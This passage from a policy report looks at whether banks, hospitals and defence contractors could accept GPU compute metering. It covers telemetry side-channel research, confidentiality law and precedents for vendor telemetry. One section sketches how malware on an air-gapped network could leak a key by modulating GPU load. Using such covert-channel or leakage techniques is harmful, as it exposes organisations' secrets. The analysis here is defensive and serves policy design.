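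### How far these attacks apply to metering

In most of these studies, the attacker is another customer who has to obtain the readings. Outbound reporting removes that obstacle by deliberately sending the readings to a recipient. Unlike a neighbouring tenant, the recipient would also know whose machines the readings came from, receive months of readings instead of two minutes, and be able to compare them with readings from thousands of other customers.

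The leakage studies sampled several times a second or faster, while Fleet Intelligence sends data once a minute by default. A one-second delay, like the one in the age experiment, would usually not show up at that rate. A vendor or regulator also has less motive than an attacker to misuse the information. Harm to a business is more likely to come from someone else obtaining the records through a breach, a dishonest employee or a court order.

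The leakage research therefore supports a limited version of the objection. Researchers have shown several times, on different hardware, that detailed telemetry can reveal which known model or application a customer is running. The evidence that it reveals facts about individual people is much weaker and comes from conditions that ordinary metering would not create.

### Nvidia's advice to disable telemetry

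Chaudhuri and colleagues told Nvidia about their findings before publication. By their account, Nvidia replied that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and Multi-Instance GPU (Nvidia's system for partitioning a chip among users). It also told them it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

The report is credible, but the record of it is second-hand. Fu and colleagues repeat the advice and attribute it to the same exchange. Nvidia thanks the four *Energon* researchers by name on its acknowledgements page, which supports their claim that they reported something, but the page doesn't describe the finding or the advice.

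Nvidia takes a similar position on a narrower set of measurements. Its white paper *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* warns that someone could use profiling counters to infer what a device is doing, so the chips disable the counters when confidential-computing mode is fully on. The chips also block remote-management tools from reaching a tenant's data and limit them to anonymous information about the card's health. Nvidia's developer blog gives the same reason for disabling the counters on the H100. Neither document expressly says that the chips also stop reporting power and temperature.

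Shared systems may still expose those readings. Fu and colleagues found that an ordinary process confined to one partition of the A100 they used could read the power draw of the whole GPU. An operator would have had to restrict access to prevent this.

Nvidia turns off detailed counters to protect its most security-conscious customers, so a meter that relies on those counters would require Nvidia to leave them on for the same customers. A meter that counts only total operations might avoid this conflict, depending on how a chip designer implemented it.

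Disabling telemetry would not stop every leak either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, points out that language models generate text in a predictable sequence of memory accesses, which another tenant might be able to observe even when the victim uses a trusted execution environment. Researchers have not yet studied such leaks systematically for transformers.

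### How much data each kind of metering collects

Reading nine counters once a second produces 777,600 readings per GPU per day (9 × 86,400), or about 23.3 million in a 30-day month, whereas a monthly compute total is a single number. The table compares these volumes with the measurements in the studies.

| Measurement | Values per GPU | What researchers inferred from it |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1 a month | Nothing in these studies |
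| Nine counters, once a minute | 12,960 a day | Nothing in these studies |
| Nine counters, once a second | 777,600 a day | Whether the GPU was training a model |
| Power and temperature, 7 times a second | About 1.2 million a day | Family and structure of known models |
| Whole-GPU power, 50 times a second | About 4.3 million a day | A rough age estimate, with repeated requests |
| Current in the power cable, 10 million times a second | 864 billion a day | Training, inference or non-AI work |

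The number of readings is only a rough guide to how sensitive they are. Power, temperature and utilisation tend to rise together, so nine counters carry much less than nine times the information of one. Reading a sensor more often can also add little. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) polled a GPU's power every 50 milliseconds, but each value was a one-second average, so the readings could not resolve short bursts of text generation.

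Detecting training takes far less data than a continuous record would contain. Rahman and Tajdari achieved 98.15% accuracy with five-second windows of 45 readings each. A system that kept all 777,600 readings from each day would hold surplus data that other people could use to answer their own questions.

### A bank, a hospital and a defence contractor

Three invented examples compare a monthly total with a detailed record. In each, a rival has obtained a different buyer's workload measurements.

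A bank runs a fraud-detection model on 64 GPUs. The GPUs run at 40% of capacity, except during a six-hour retraining job each week, when they run at 90%. With four such jobs in a 30-day month, each GPU does the equivalent of 300 hours of work at full capacity. If the bank adds a fifth job after a wave of fraud, the total rises by 1%, to 303 hours. A slightly busier month for card payments would have the same effect, so a rival could not detect the extra job from the monthly total.

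Power readings taken once a second would probably show when each job began and how long it took. Researchers have demonstrated the central step, separating training from other work, though not on fraud-detection systems. A series of timestamped labels would reveal the same schedule without any power readings. From the schedule, the rival could only guess that the bank had suffered a new kind of fraud, because the bank might simply have installed a better model.

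Workload measurements can reveal a hospital's patient load. Suppose a hospital uses one GPU to analyse scans, and each scan occupies it for 20 seconds. If the GPU is busy for three hours a day, it processes 540 scans. Detailed readings would also show how the scans were spread through the day, including how many arrived at night or during an outbreak of illness.

In this example, the monthly total would also reveal the number of scans. A rival who knew that the software takes 20 seconds per scan could divide the 90 hours of use by that time and get 16,200 scans. This works only because the GPU does a single job that takes a predictable amount of time. If the hospital also used it for research and for transcribing doctors' notes, the total would mix all three. None of the studies above estimated patient numbers from GPU measurements, so this example is conjecture, although the arithmetic is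 simple. Learning something about a particular patient would be much harder, and the age experiment comes closest to demonstrating it.

A defence contractor that normally uses its GPUs at 30% of capacity might run them at 90% for ten days to meet an urgent request. Utilisation readings would show when the surge started and ended, with no need for a classifier, but not why it happened. A rival might guess that the contractor had won a new contract, and a foreign intelligence service might guess that a military operation was under way, but either would need other information to support the guess.

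The monthly total would also reveal the surge. Each GPU does the equivalent of 216 hours at full capacity in a normal month and 360 in the month of the surge, an increase of two-thirds. The rival would learn of it only after the month ended and would not know the exact dates. Reporting once a year would hide it better, since the same ten days would raise the annual total by only about 5%. For this buyer, how often the site reports a total could matter as much as what the total measures.

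## What banks, healthcare firms and defence contractors must keep confidential

The second premise of the argument for refusal covers information that firms keep confidential because of law, contract or self-interest. A defence contractor, for example, might want to hide a surge in its computing even if no law required it to. The legal part is the easiest to check because the rules are public. Most of them protect information about patients, customers or government programmes, and hardly any mention machines' measurements of their own operation. A compliance officer therefore has to decide whether a power reading falls into a category that lawmakers wrote for medical records or weapon drawings, and then whether the vendor may receive it.

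### Patient information under HIPAA

The main US health privacy law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Its privacy rules bind "covered entities": health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and providers that send health information electronically for transactions such as insurance claims. A drug company that uses accelerators to design molecules is not usually a covered entity, so its concerns about metering mostly involve trade secrets.

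HIPAA protects health information that meets three conditions in *§ 160.103 Definitions*, from the eCFR, the government's online copy of the rule. The information must come from a healthcare provider, health plan, clearinghouse or employer, relate to someone's health, their care or the payment for it, and either identify that person or give a reasonable basis for believing that someone could use it to identify them.

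Neither a monthly compute total for a hospital's GPUs nor a label such as "inference" meets this definition, because both describe machines and identify nobody. A time series is less clear. If a hospital uses one GPU only to analyse scans, each burst of activity corresponds to one patient, and the hospital could match the bursts to its appointment book, though an outsider normally could not. A vendor's employee who knew that a politician had a scan at a small clinic on a Sunday night might pick out the right burst, but would learn little beyond how long the software ran. Reporting only hourly averages would mostly remove that risk.

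Job and container names are more likely to cause trouble, because staff often choose them and someone may name a job after a patient's record number. A meter that exported such names would send out protected information along with harmless readings. The hospital can avoid this by leaving the names out, but only if it knows that the meter collects them.

Confidentiality duties apply most clearly to records of a workload's code or data. HIPAA protects training data drawn from identifiable patient records. It may also protect a copy of the weights of a model trained on that data, because models can memorise passages of it. A hash of a large weights file identifies nobody, but a hash of a short record, such as a patient's record number, might, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched.

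### When a vendor becomes a business associate

A company that handles protected health information on behalf of a covered entity is its "business associate" and takes on legal duties of its own. HHS, the US health department, says that a company selling software to a hospital is not a business associate if it has no access to patient information, but becomes one if it hosts that information or sees it while troubleshooting. On this reasoning, a chip vendor that receives only temperature and power readings is not a business associate, but one that receives a copy of a GPU's memory after a crash probably is.

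In its guidance on cloud computing, HHS treats a provider that stores encrypted patient data as a business associate under HIPAA, even if the provider has no key to decrypt it. *The Office of Civil Rights Issues Demanding HIPAA Guidance* (2016), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the exceptions for cloud providers as very limited. A hospital that rents accelerators to process patient records will therefore generally need a business associate contract with its cloud provider, whether or not the chips have a meter.

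The hospital's contract with the provider limits how the provider may use and disclose patient information. The provider must also analyse its security risks and notify the hospital of breaches. HHS waives the notification requirement if the provider encrypted the data to the department's standard and the key remains safe. Subcontractors that handle the data have similar duties.

Part of the cloud guidance could apply even to a meter that never touches patient data. HHS tells providers to consider the risk that an intruder could reach the administrative tools that manage storage, memory and processors. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent needs administrator rights to install, so a cautious provider would include it in its risk analysis, which takes staff time even if every reading the agent sends is harmless.

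A business associate contract can let a vendor receive patient information only for work done on behalf of the hospital, such as diagnosing its faulty chips. Checking whether the hospital obeyed a rule on AI training is not done on its behalf, so the contract could not authorise a vendor or regulator to receive patient information for that purpose. The hospital would need another legal ground, such as the patients' authorisation or a law that required the disclosure.

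### Personal data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It applies across the economy, so European banks, hospitals and defence contractors all have to follow it. It does not protect information about companies as such. The GDPR therefore covers a log showing which employee ran which job, but not a bank's compute total, even if the bank considers that total secret.

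Whether data counts as identifiable can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) dealt with comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditor Deloitte. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

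The court held that coded data of this kind may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the people concerned. But the duty to tell people where their data will go depends on whether the organisation that collected it can identify them. The board could identify the authors, so it had to inform them before the transfer, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

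A European hospital might send a vendor a record of each scan job under a random code and keep the list that matches codes to patients. The hospital would probably be handling personal data, so it would have to tell patients about the vendor, even though the vendor itself may not be handling personal data. Readings for a whole server would be much harder to connect to anyone because they mix jobs for many patients.

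If the readings do include personal data, the hospital's obligations depend on how the vendor uses them. A vendor that acts only on the hospital's instructions is a "processor", and a contract with specified terms covers the arrangement. But if the vendor uses the data for its own purposes, such as improving its failure-prediction models, it is normally a "controller", and the hospital needs a separate legal ground for giving it the data. Rules on international transfers also apply if the personal data is sent to the United States.

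The definition could still change. The European Commission proposed writing the recipient-dependent approach into it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had instead agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data. The Council, which represents the member states, must still negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. Either version would leave compute totals outside the law.

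### Customer secrecy in banking

US banks must protect "nonpublic personal information" about consumers under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The term covers what customers tell the bank, their transactions, and other information the bank obtains in serving them. Banks may share this information with outside companies in some circumstances, including after giving customers notice and a chance to opt out. They must require service providers by contract to protect it. The act covers people who use financial products for personal or household purposes, so it does not protect corporate borrowers.

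England and Switzerland go further. Under English law, banks have owed their customers a duty of secrecy since the 1924 case *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England*, and the duty protects companies as well as individuals. The court recognised exceptions, including when the law compels disclosure or the customer consents to it. Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act makes it a crime for bank staff and agents to reveal client secrets intentionally, punishable by up to three years in prison.

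Ordinary accelerator readings reveal little that these laws protect. A fraud-detection system checks payments from thousands of people at once, so its power draw reveals nothing about any one of them. The risk is greater for work on behalf of a single large client, though, as with hospitals, it comes more from job labels than from power readings. If an investment bank ran heavy simulations for a takeover and labelled the job with the target company's name, an exported job log could reveal the deal.

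### Third-party risk rules for banks

Bank supervisors also care about dependence on outside companies, even where no customer data is shared. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published joint guidance on third-party relationships. It defines these relationships broadly, so a free monitoring service can count as one. The guidance covers planning, vendor selection, contract terms, monitoring and the end of the relationship. Banks should give more attention to vendors that support critical activities.

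The guidance affects how banks approve outside services, though it does not have the force of law and does not ban telemetry. Before a bank enrolled its GPUs in such a service, its staff would ask what the service collects, who else can see the data, which subcontractors store it, and how the bank could leave. They would also want contract terms on confidentiality, audits and security incidents. For Fleet Intelligence, they could answer some of these questions from the agent's published source code. A bank would find it harder to approve a compulsory version whose settings Nvidia had not yet specified.

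The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes many of the same expectations legally binding for banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Its definition of an "ICT service" includes hardware services, including technical support that a hardware maker provides through software or firmware updates. A chip vendor that continues to provide such services could fall within the act, but a one-off chip sale probably would not.

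Every contract a bank signs for an ICT service must describe the service, state the countries where the provider will process and store data, and include terms on confidentiality, data recovery and termination. The bank must enter the contract in a register that its supervisor can inspect. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also state whether the provider may subcontract it and on what conditions, and the bank and its supervisors must have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the provider. Another EU regulation, from 2025, requires banks to assess the risks of these subcontractors and gives banks a say over material changes.

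These audit rights let the bank inspect the vendor. A meter gives the vendor a view into the bank, which no general provision of DORA forbids or approves. Whether the meter can interrupt the bank's work matters more under DORA. A tool that only collects readings can fail without stopping a payment, but an expired offline licence could halt fraud detection, so the licence issuer might count as supporting a critical function. The bank would then need the stricter audit terms and a tested exit plan, even if the issuer received only a compute total.

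The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* draft also lists DORA among the laws it would amend, and its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announcement describes the package as simplifying cyber reporting and data protection. This reporting covers what companies tell authorities about cyber incidents, not what chips report about their workloads.

### Defence contractors' business systems and controlled information

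A defence contractor usually has several kinds of computer system, which fall under very different rules. Its payroll and marketing systems may hold nothing the government controls, in which case ordinary commercial law applies. Systems that hold federal contract information must also meet 15 basic security requirements. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) describes federal contract information as non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract.

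Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. It is information that the government, or a company acting for it, creates or holds and that a law or policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Engineering drawings for a military vehicle are a typical example. Contractors must protect CUI under the clause DFARS 252.204-7012, which refers to 110 security requirements in a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. They must also report cyber incidents to the department within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days.

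A contractor that stores CUI with a cloud company must choose one that meets the government's FedRAMP Moderate security standard or an equivalent. Summit 7, which sells compliance services, lists this among the duties still in force in its post *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review*.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme for checking compliance, was due to start requiring outside assessments of many contractors on 10 November 2026. The Department of War suspended that phase on 13 July, so contractors assess themselves against the 110 requirements every three years and affirm their compliance annually. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, a companion memo required contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations. The department still carries out some assessments itself.

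The suspension removed an audit but left the security duties in place. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, from a North Carolina business centre that advises military suppliers, points out that a signed affirmation is a representation to the government, so more now depends on its accuracy. An executive who must sign one has reason to be wary of software that sends data out of the system. The rules may change again. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, and NCMBC notes that a proposed government-wide rule on CUI is moving towards a newer version of the standard.

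### Whether telemetry counts as controlled information

A contractor's GPU power and temperature readings do not obviously fit the definition of CUI, because the contractor takes them for its own purposes and no general rule requires agencies to safeguard them. The status of configuration data is less clear. The federal list of CUI categories includes information about the vulnerabilities of information systems, and the CMMC rules separately cover "security protection data", such as security logs and the configuration of protected machines. Fleet Intelligence records driver and operating-system versions, which could help an attacker find unpatched flaws. A contractor might reasonably restrict those records while treating a compute total as harmless.

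Contractors do not always know what the government considers controlled. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that companies complained of inconsistent marking of controlled unclassified information (CUI). If officials mark similar drawings differently, a contractor cannot expect a clear answer about new kinds of records such as metering logs, and many would withhold them to be safe.

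NIST SP 800-171 also restricts the connection itself. It requires contractors to control links to outside systems, monitor traffic at the network's boundary, and block all traffic by default except what they choose to allow. An agent that contacts Nvidia every minute needs such an exception, so the security team has to justify the connection, describe it in the system's security plan and watch it for misuse. This work is nearly the same whether the agent sends a full time series or a single total, because an attacker who takes over the agent can use the open connection either way.

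### Export-controlled technical data

Some CUI is also subject to export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data, meaning information needed to design, build, operate or repair military equipment. Showing such data to a foreign national, even inside the United States, can count as an export, which generally requires a licence or an exemption.

A GPU's utilisation history is very unlikely to be technical data, because it does not show how to build a missile, but the simulation code and results on the same GPU may well be. A metering system that copied the code or results would need to keep them from the vendor's foreign employees, including support staff abroad. An international inspection body would have the same difficulty with its inspectors.

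Encryption helps more under the arms regulations than under HIPAA. Since 2020, they have not treated sending or storing unclassified technical data as an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a specified standard, keeps the keys from outsiders, and avoids certain countries. A contractor could therefore keep an encrypted copy of this data with an outside company for a later inspection, but it would need authorisation before letting a foreign inspector read it.

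### Classified systems

Contractors that hold classified information must follow Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known as the NISPOM rule. The government must authorise each computer system before the contractor processes classified information on it. Anyone with access must have a security clearance and a need to know the information. Neither an AI regulator nor a chip vendor would meet these conditions merely because it had a legitimate interest in how the contractor used its GPUs.

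On these systems, even total compute use could be secret. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something that needs protection. For example, twelve monthly totals for a site might show when a secret programme expanded, even if no single month's total would. Officials would decide case by case, so totals would not be classified automatically.

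Security agencies also have long experience with hardware that leaks information. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on electrical and radio emissions that reveal what a machine is processing. Officials who enforce TEMPEST standards are unlikely to accept that a power trace is harmless just because it contains no text.

### How an air gap works

Many classified networks, and some sensitive commercial ones, are air-gapped, meaning they have no wired or wireless connection to the internet or to less trusted systems. Several computers may still share the isolated network, and the government links some classified sites to one another over encrypted lines. Software updates and other data enter on removable media after checks. Getting data out is harder because anything that leaves could contain secrets.

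A typical transfer out of a classified network goes like this:

1. A user asks to release a particular file and explains why.
2. A trained reviewer checks that its contents are unclassified, including hidden fields and earlier versions of the text.
3. An authorised person converts the file to a simple format if necessary, scans it, and copies it to a new disc or drive.
4. Someone records what left, who approved it and where it went, and often a second person checks the copy.
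5. The recipient loads the file on an outside machine. The drive does not go back into the isolated network without going through the controls again.

A monthly compute total fits this procedure well because the reviewer can read one number, consider whether it reveals anything, and round it if so. But a site that collects nine readings from each of 64 GPUs every minute produces 829,440 values a day. A person could not meaningfully check them all, even if the site bundled them into one file.

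A long series of readings could also carry a hidden message. Malicious software on the isolated network could run a GPU at high load for a minute to send a 1, or leave it idle for a minute to send a 0. At one bit per minute, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four hours. The readings would be accurate, so checking them for tampering would find nothing wrong. A rounded monthly total could carry almost no hidden data.

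An air-gapped network cannot report continuously to an outside recipient, because a permanent link would remove the air gap. Nvidia's offline mode avoids this conflict but gives up the live feed. Some classified networks have an intermediate option called a cross-domain system, a controlled gateway that lets approved types of message pass between networks of different sensitivity. It can automatically filter short messages in a fixed format, so officials could in principle approve one for a meter's reports. The network would then no longer have an air gap, and the site would have to persuade officials that a report on AI workloads was worth the added risk.

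### Trade secrets and client contracts

For many companies, the most relevant rules are trade secret laws. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers business and technical information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive uses a similar test. A retraining schedule might qualify, as might a record of a month-long surge in computing or a compute total that revealed the scale of a secret project.

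Trade secret law lets a company disclose its own secrets, but careless disclosure can end the protection. A company that sends workload readings to a vendor without a confidentiality agreement may struggle to show later that it took reasonable measures to keep the readings secret. Companies usually address this with a contract that limits what the vendor can do with the readings. Corporate lawyers are used to drafting such contracts, though here they have a reason to ask how Nvidia uses fault data from all its customers.

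Giving metering data to a regulator raises a different concern, because journalists and competitors can request government records. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least where a company customarily keeps the information private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A metering law could expressly provide that assurance. Without it, a cautious company would have to assume that a rival might obtain its figures through a records request.

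Client contracts can be stricter than any of these laws. For example, a company might run drug-discovery models for several pharmaceutical firms, and one client's contract might define confidential information as anything about its project, including how much computing it uses. If that client has a dedicated set of GPUs, disclosing even a monthly total for those machines could breach the contract. A total for the whole company would probably be safe because it would combine many clients' usage. The company could ask its clients for permission, but it might have to negotiate with each one separately.

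Such contracts vary, and most are private, so nobody can say how many would cover telemetry. They often allow disclosures that the law requires.

### Voluntary reporting and legal mandates

Much of the law above has a similar exception. HIPAA permits disclosures that another law requires, and English banking secrecy does not apply when the law compels disclosure. If Congress required every large GPU owner to report its compute use, American hospitals and banks could cite few confidentiality rules as grounds for refusing.

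Nvidia's planned requirement is a condition of supply, not a law, so a neocloud could not tell a client that the law had forced it to share the client's usage data. The legal objection is therefore stronger against Nvidia's requirement than against the statutes that governance researchers usually have in mind.

Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies the use of personal data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. A European hospital therefore could not rely on an American metering statute to justify sending personal data to the US government, but it could send a compute total, which contains no personal data.

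### Which levels of metering the rules allow

The law generally allows banks, hospitals and contractors on unclassified defence work to disclose usage totals. None of the general rules above bars a bank or hospital from disclosing how many chip-hours it used last month, although a client contract might. Classified work is the main exception, because officials may decide that the total is secret.

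The claim that approving a meter is costly is plausible, but much of the expense comes from the connection and the vendor relationship, and would arise even if the meter sent one number a month through an agent that stayed online. An owner that calculates its own total and sends it by letter avoids most of this work, though the recipient then has to trust the figure. More detailed readings add to the cost because someone must check what they could reveal. There appear to be no published figures for what approval costs a bank, hospital or contractor, so the claim is inferred from the steps the rules require.

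The table assumes that the recipient is a chip vendor or AI regulator and that no law compels the report. It also assumes that the owner occasionally sends the totals and the labels, while software that stays connected sends the time series. Client contracts could make the rule in any cell stricter.

| Level | Banks | Healthcare firms | Defence contractors: CUI systems | Defence contractors: classified systems |
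|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed, unless the figure is itself CUI | Allowed with conditions: officials must find the figure unclassified |
| Type of workload | Not addressed | Not addressed, unless a label refers to a patient | Not addressed, unless the label reveals CUI | Allowed with conditions: officials must find the label unclassified |
| Time series | Allowed with conditions: a vendor review and suitable contract terms | Allowed with conditions: a security review and a check that nobody could link readings to patients | Allowed with conditions: an approved outside connection and a check for CUI | Barred as a continuous feed from an air-gapped system |
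| Code or data records | Allowed with conditions: a legal ground for sharing any customer data | Barred for identifiable patient data without authorisation or another legal ground | Allowed with conditions: only for recipients entitled to hold CUI, with export licences where necessary | Barred for recipients without clearance and a need to know |

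## Metering and vendor telemetry that these buyers have accepted or refused

Banks, hospitals and contractors can legally share a good deal of information about their computing, but they may still refuse out of self-interest. The best evidence of whether they would is how buyers have treated earlier products that report on their own use, such as mainframes, storage systems and office software. Most of this evidence comes from vendors' manuals and contracts, which show what customers can switch off and what they lose by doing so, but not how many do it. The Dutch government's dispute with Microsoft is better documented because the government published its findings and what it finally accepted.

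### IBM's monthly mainframe reports

Big banks are among the main users of mainframes, large central computers that process high volumes of transactions. IBM charges monthly for much of the software that runs on them. A customer can pay based on the machine's full capacity or, for eligible products, on how heavily it uses the parts of the machine where the software runs. The second method, called sub-capacity pricing, can be much cheaper, but it requires metering that use.

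The meter is the Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool, a free IBM program. According to IBM's *Using the Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool* (2024), the monthly cycle works like this:

1. The mainframe's operating systems record how busy each partition is and which products are running in it. (A partition is a section of the machine with its own operating system.) On IBM's main operating system, z/OS, each record covers an hour at most.
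2. The customer gathers these records from the second day of one month to the first day of the next, then runs the tool on its own mainframe or on a Windows or Linux computer.
3. For each hour, the tool finds the partitions where a product was active and adds up their average use over four hours. The highest sum in the month sets the charge for that product.
4. The customer reviews the result, which opens in an ordinary spreadsheet program, adds comments if necessary, and submits it to IBM by the ninth of the month.

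Suppose a database product runs in two partitions whose four-hour averages are 300 and 200 units of capacity at 11 a.m., and 100 and 350 at 2 a.m. IBM charges for 500 units, the larger of the two combined totals, even though the partitions' separate peaks total 650. If the machine has a capacity of 1,000 units and the customer sends no report that month, IBM charges for all 1,000.

The report is closer to a compute total than to a time series, although it also includes some details for each partition. A peak can reveal information that isn't visible in a total. In the earlier example, the defence contractor's ten-day surge raised its monthly total by two-thirds but would triple its reported peak.

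Some customers also tell IBM what kind of work they do. IBM offers a lower price for z/OS in partitions dedicated to qualifying applications. The customer claims it by giving the partition a name that begins with "ZNAL" or by choosing a licence setting when the system starts. Either one amounts to a workload label, but customers apply it themselves and save money by doing so.

A customer could lower its bill by under-reporting, so IBM has reason to check. IBM's contract requires customers to keep the underlying records for at least six months in case questions arise. Each machine must also send IBM a weekly set of availability data for audits. The data usually travels over IBM's remote support link, but customers can email the files or mail them on a DVD or USB drive, so a site without a permanent outside connection can still take part.

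Other software companies bill from the same records. Broadcom's *How to upload the SCRT REPORT monthly* describes separate Broadcom and IBM reports, each covering only that company's products. Slides from 21st Century Software (2026), which sells a mainframe operating system, give the same monthly timetable for its own customers.

IBM's manual does not name any customers, so it cannot prove that a particular bank files these reports. But a bank that refused would pay every month for capacity it did not use, so probably few large banks have refused. The arrangement is probably the strongest evidence that banks will let a vendor measure how much computing they do.

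### Storage arrays and dark sites

A storage array is a cabinet of drives, with its own controllers, that holds data for many servers. Manufacturers collect diagnostics from arrays in their customers' buildings so they can replace parts before a failure causes data loss. Hospitals and banks keep some of their most sensitive records on these arrays.

NetApp turns on its AutoSupport service by default, and the storage array starts sending messages 24 hours later. The messages report the system's health and can go to NetApp, its partners and the customer's own staff. When a fault occurs, many of these messages automatically open a support case. NetApp also analyses regular diagnostic data for signs of future trouble.

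Customers can disable AutoSupport at any time. NetApp's *How to disable autosupport?* warns that those who do will lose predictive analytics and automatic shipments of replacement disks. By default, the array still collects the information and stores it locally, where an engineer could use it after a fault. NetApp recommends leaving the service on unless a data security policy prohibits it. Broadcom's *Disable AutoSupport on NetApp storage arrays* gives instructions for turning it off because users at secure sites may not want notifications sent to NetApp.

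Pure Storage, which now trades as Everpure, collects more. Its arrays send logs every 30 seconds (*Customer Support Guide*, 2024), twice as often as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does by default. Under the *Pure1 Terms of Use*, the logs cover performance, capacity, configuration and hardware faults. They may also include the name, type, size, version and usage of the customer's applications, but not the data stored on the array. Pure might learn from an application's name which patient-record system a hospital uses, or that a bank is testing a new trading platform.

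Customers must agree that this collection is necessary for subscription services and some kinds of support. Pure owns the resulting reports, although customers may send copies to their own systems or to another company. Remote repairs are more tightly controlled, because a Pure engineer can connect to an array only after the customer's local administrator opens a session.

Pure uses the term "dark site" for a place where the customer has blocked these transmissions. The customer can still register the array, which helps with managing subscriptions and support cases. To register it, the customer lets Pure manually collect a short list of facts, such as serial numbers, software version, hardware configuration and capacity. None of these shows what the array is being used for at a given moment. In 2026, Everpure added time-limited links through which dark sites can transfer files for a support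 case. Customers who choose this privacy get slower help, since Pure warns that such restrictions limit its ability to fix problems proactively.

It is unclear what share of either company's customers leave the reporting on, let alone what share of the banks and hospitals do. Even a high share might not show acceptance, because a member of Everpure's staff described its reporting as "basically opt out", and a customer who never changes a default may not have considered it. The dark-site arrangements are better evidence about refusal. Pure would have little reason to write separate terms and build separate tools for customers who block its telemetry unless there were enough of them to justify the work.

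### The Dutch government and Microsoft Office

In 2018, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to examine the diagnostic data that Microsoft collected through the business version of Office. The ministry negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations, including those of the police, the judiciary and the tax authority. At the time, most government bodies kept their documents in their own data centres.

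*Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise*, by the consultancy Privacy Company, called its findings "alarming". It reported that Office sent Microsoft between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, compared with at most 1,200 for Windows 10 on its fullest telemetry setting. Between 20 and 30 engineering teams worked with the data and could add new types of event at any time. Customers could not switch the collection off, and they could not check what it contained because Microsoft encoded the stream and had published no documentation.

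Most events described how people used the software, but some contained pieces of their work. When someone looked up a word in the online spelling checker, for example, Microsoft could collect the sentences before and after it. Microsoft kept diagnostic data for 30 days to 18 months, or longer if it saw a need. It used the data for seven purposes, including developing new products, and for any other purpose it considered compatible with those.

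Privacy Company identified eight high risks to the people whose data Microsoft collected. It advised administrators to apply new "zero exhaust" settings, which Microsoft developed during the investigation, and to block some online features. For confidential work, it suggested they consider running Office without a Microsoft account. It also suggested testing alternative software, but conceded that not every measure would be realistic.

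The Dutch government stayed with Microsoft and negotiated an improvement plan, which the two sides agreed on in October 2018. Ministers reported the results to parliament in July 2019, in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, as *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2019). They said that the original data collection had not complied with the GDPR. Microsoft had since added a setting that minimized the data collected and a way for customers to inspect it. The government tested the new version and found it satisfactory.

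It also obtained new contract terms. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) explains that Microsoft could now use the data for only three purposes: providing and improving the service, keeping it up to date, and keeping it secure. (A DPIA is a data protection impact assessment.) The terms prohibited profiling, market research and advertising unless the customer asked for them. An independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the government would publish a summary. After these changes, the ministers saw no GDPR objection to government bodies using Office, Windows 10 Enterprise or Microsoft's Azure cloud.

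Microsoft made the product changes available to business customers worldwide, but the contract covered only the central government and affiliated bodies. According to Privacy Company's *New research Microsoft Intune*, Microsoft added some of the improvements to its worldwide terms in January 2020. Few other organisations could have negotiated these changes alone, and Privacy Company advised them to bargain through a professional association. Hospitals might do the same with a chip vendor.

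Even at the lowest level of the new settings, Microsoft collected data about online features and "essential services", which include checking that a user has a valid licence. The government also told its organisations to avoid the browser version of Office and the mobile apps for the time being. Privacy Company had found that at least three of the iPhone and iPad apps sent usage data to an American marketing company.

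In a later assessment of Microsoft's Teams and file-storage services, Privacy Company found that choosing the lowest telemetry level made no difference to one category, "required service data". Its *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams, OneDrive* reports that Microsoft did not publish full details of this category, saying the data changed too often or was too commercially confidential.

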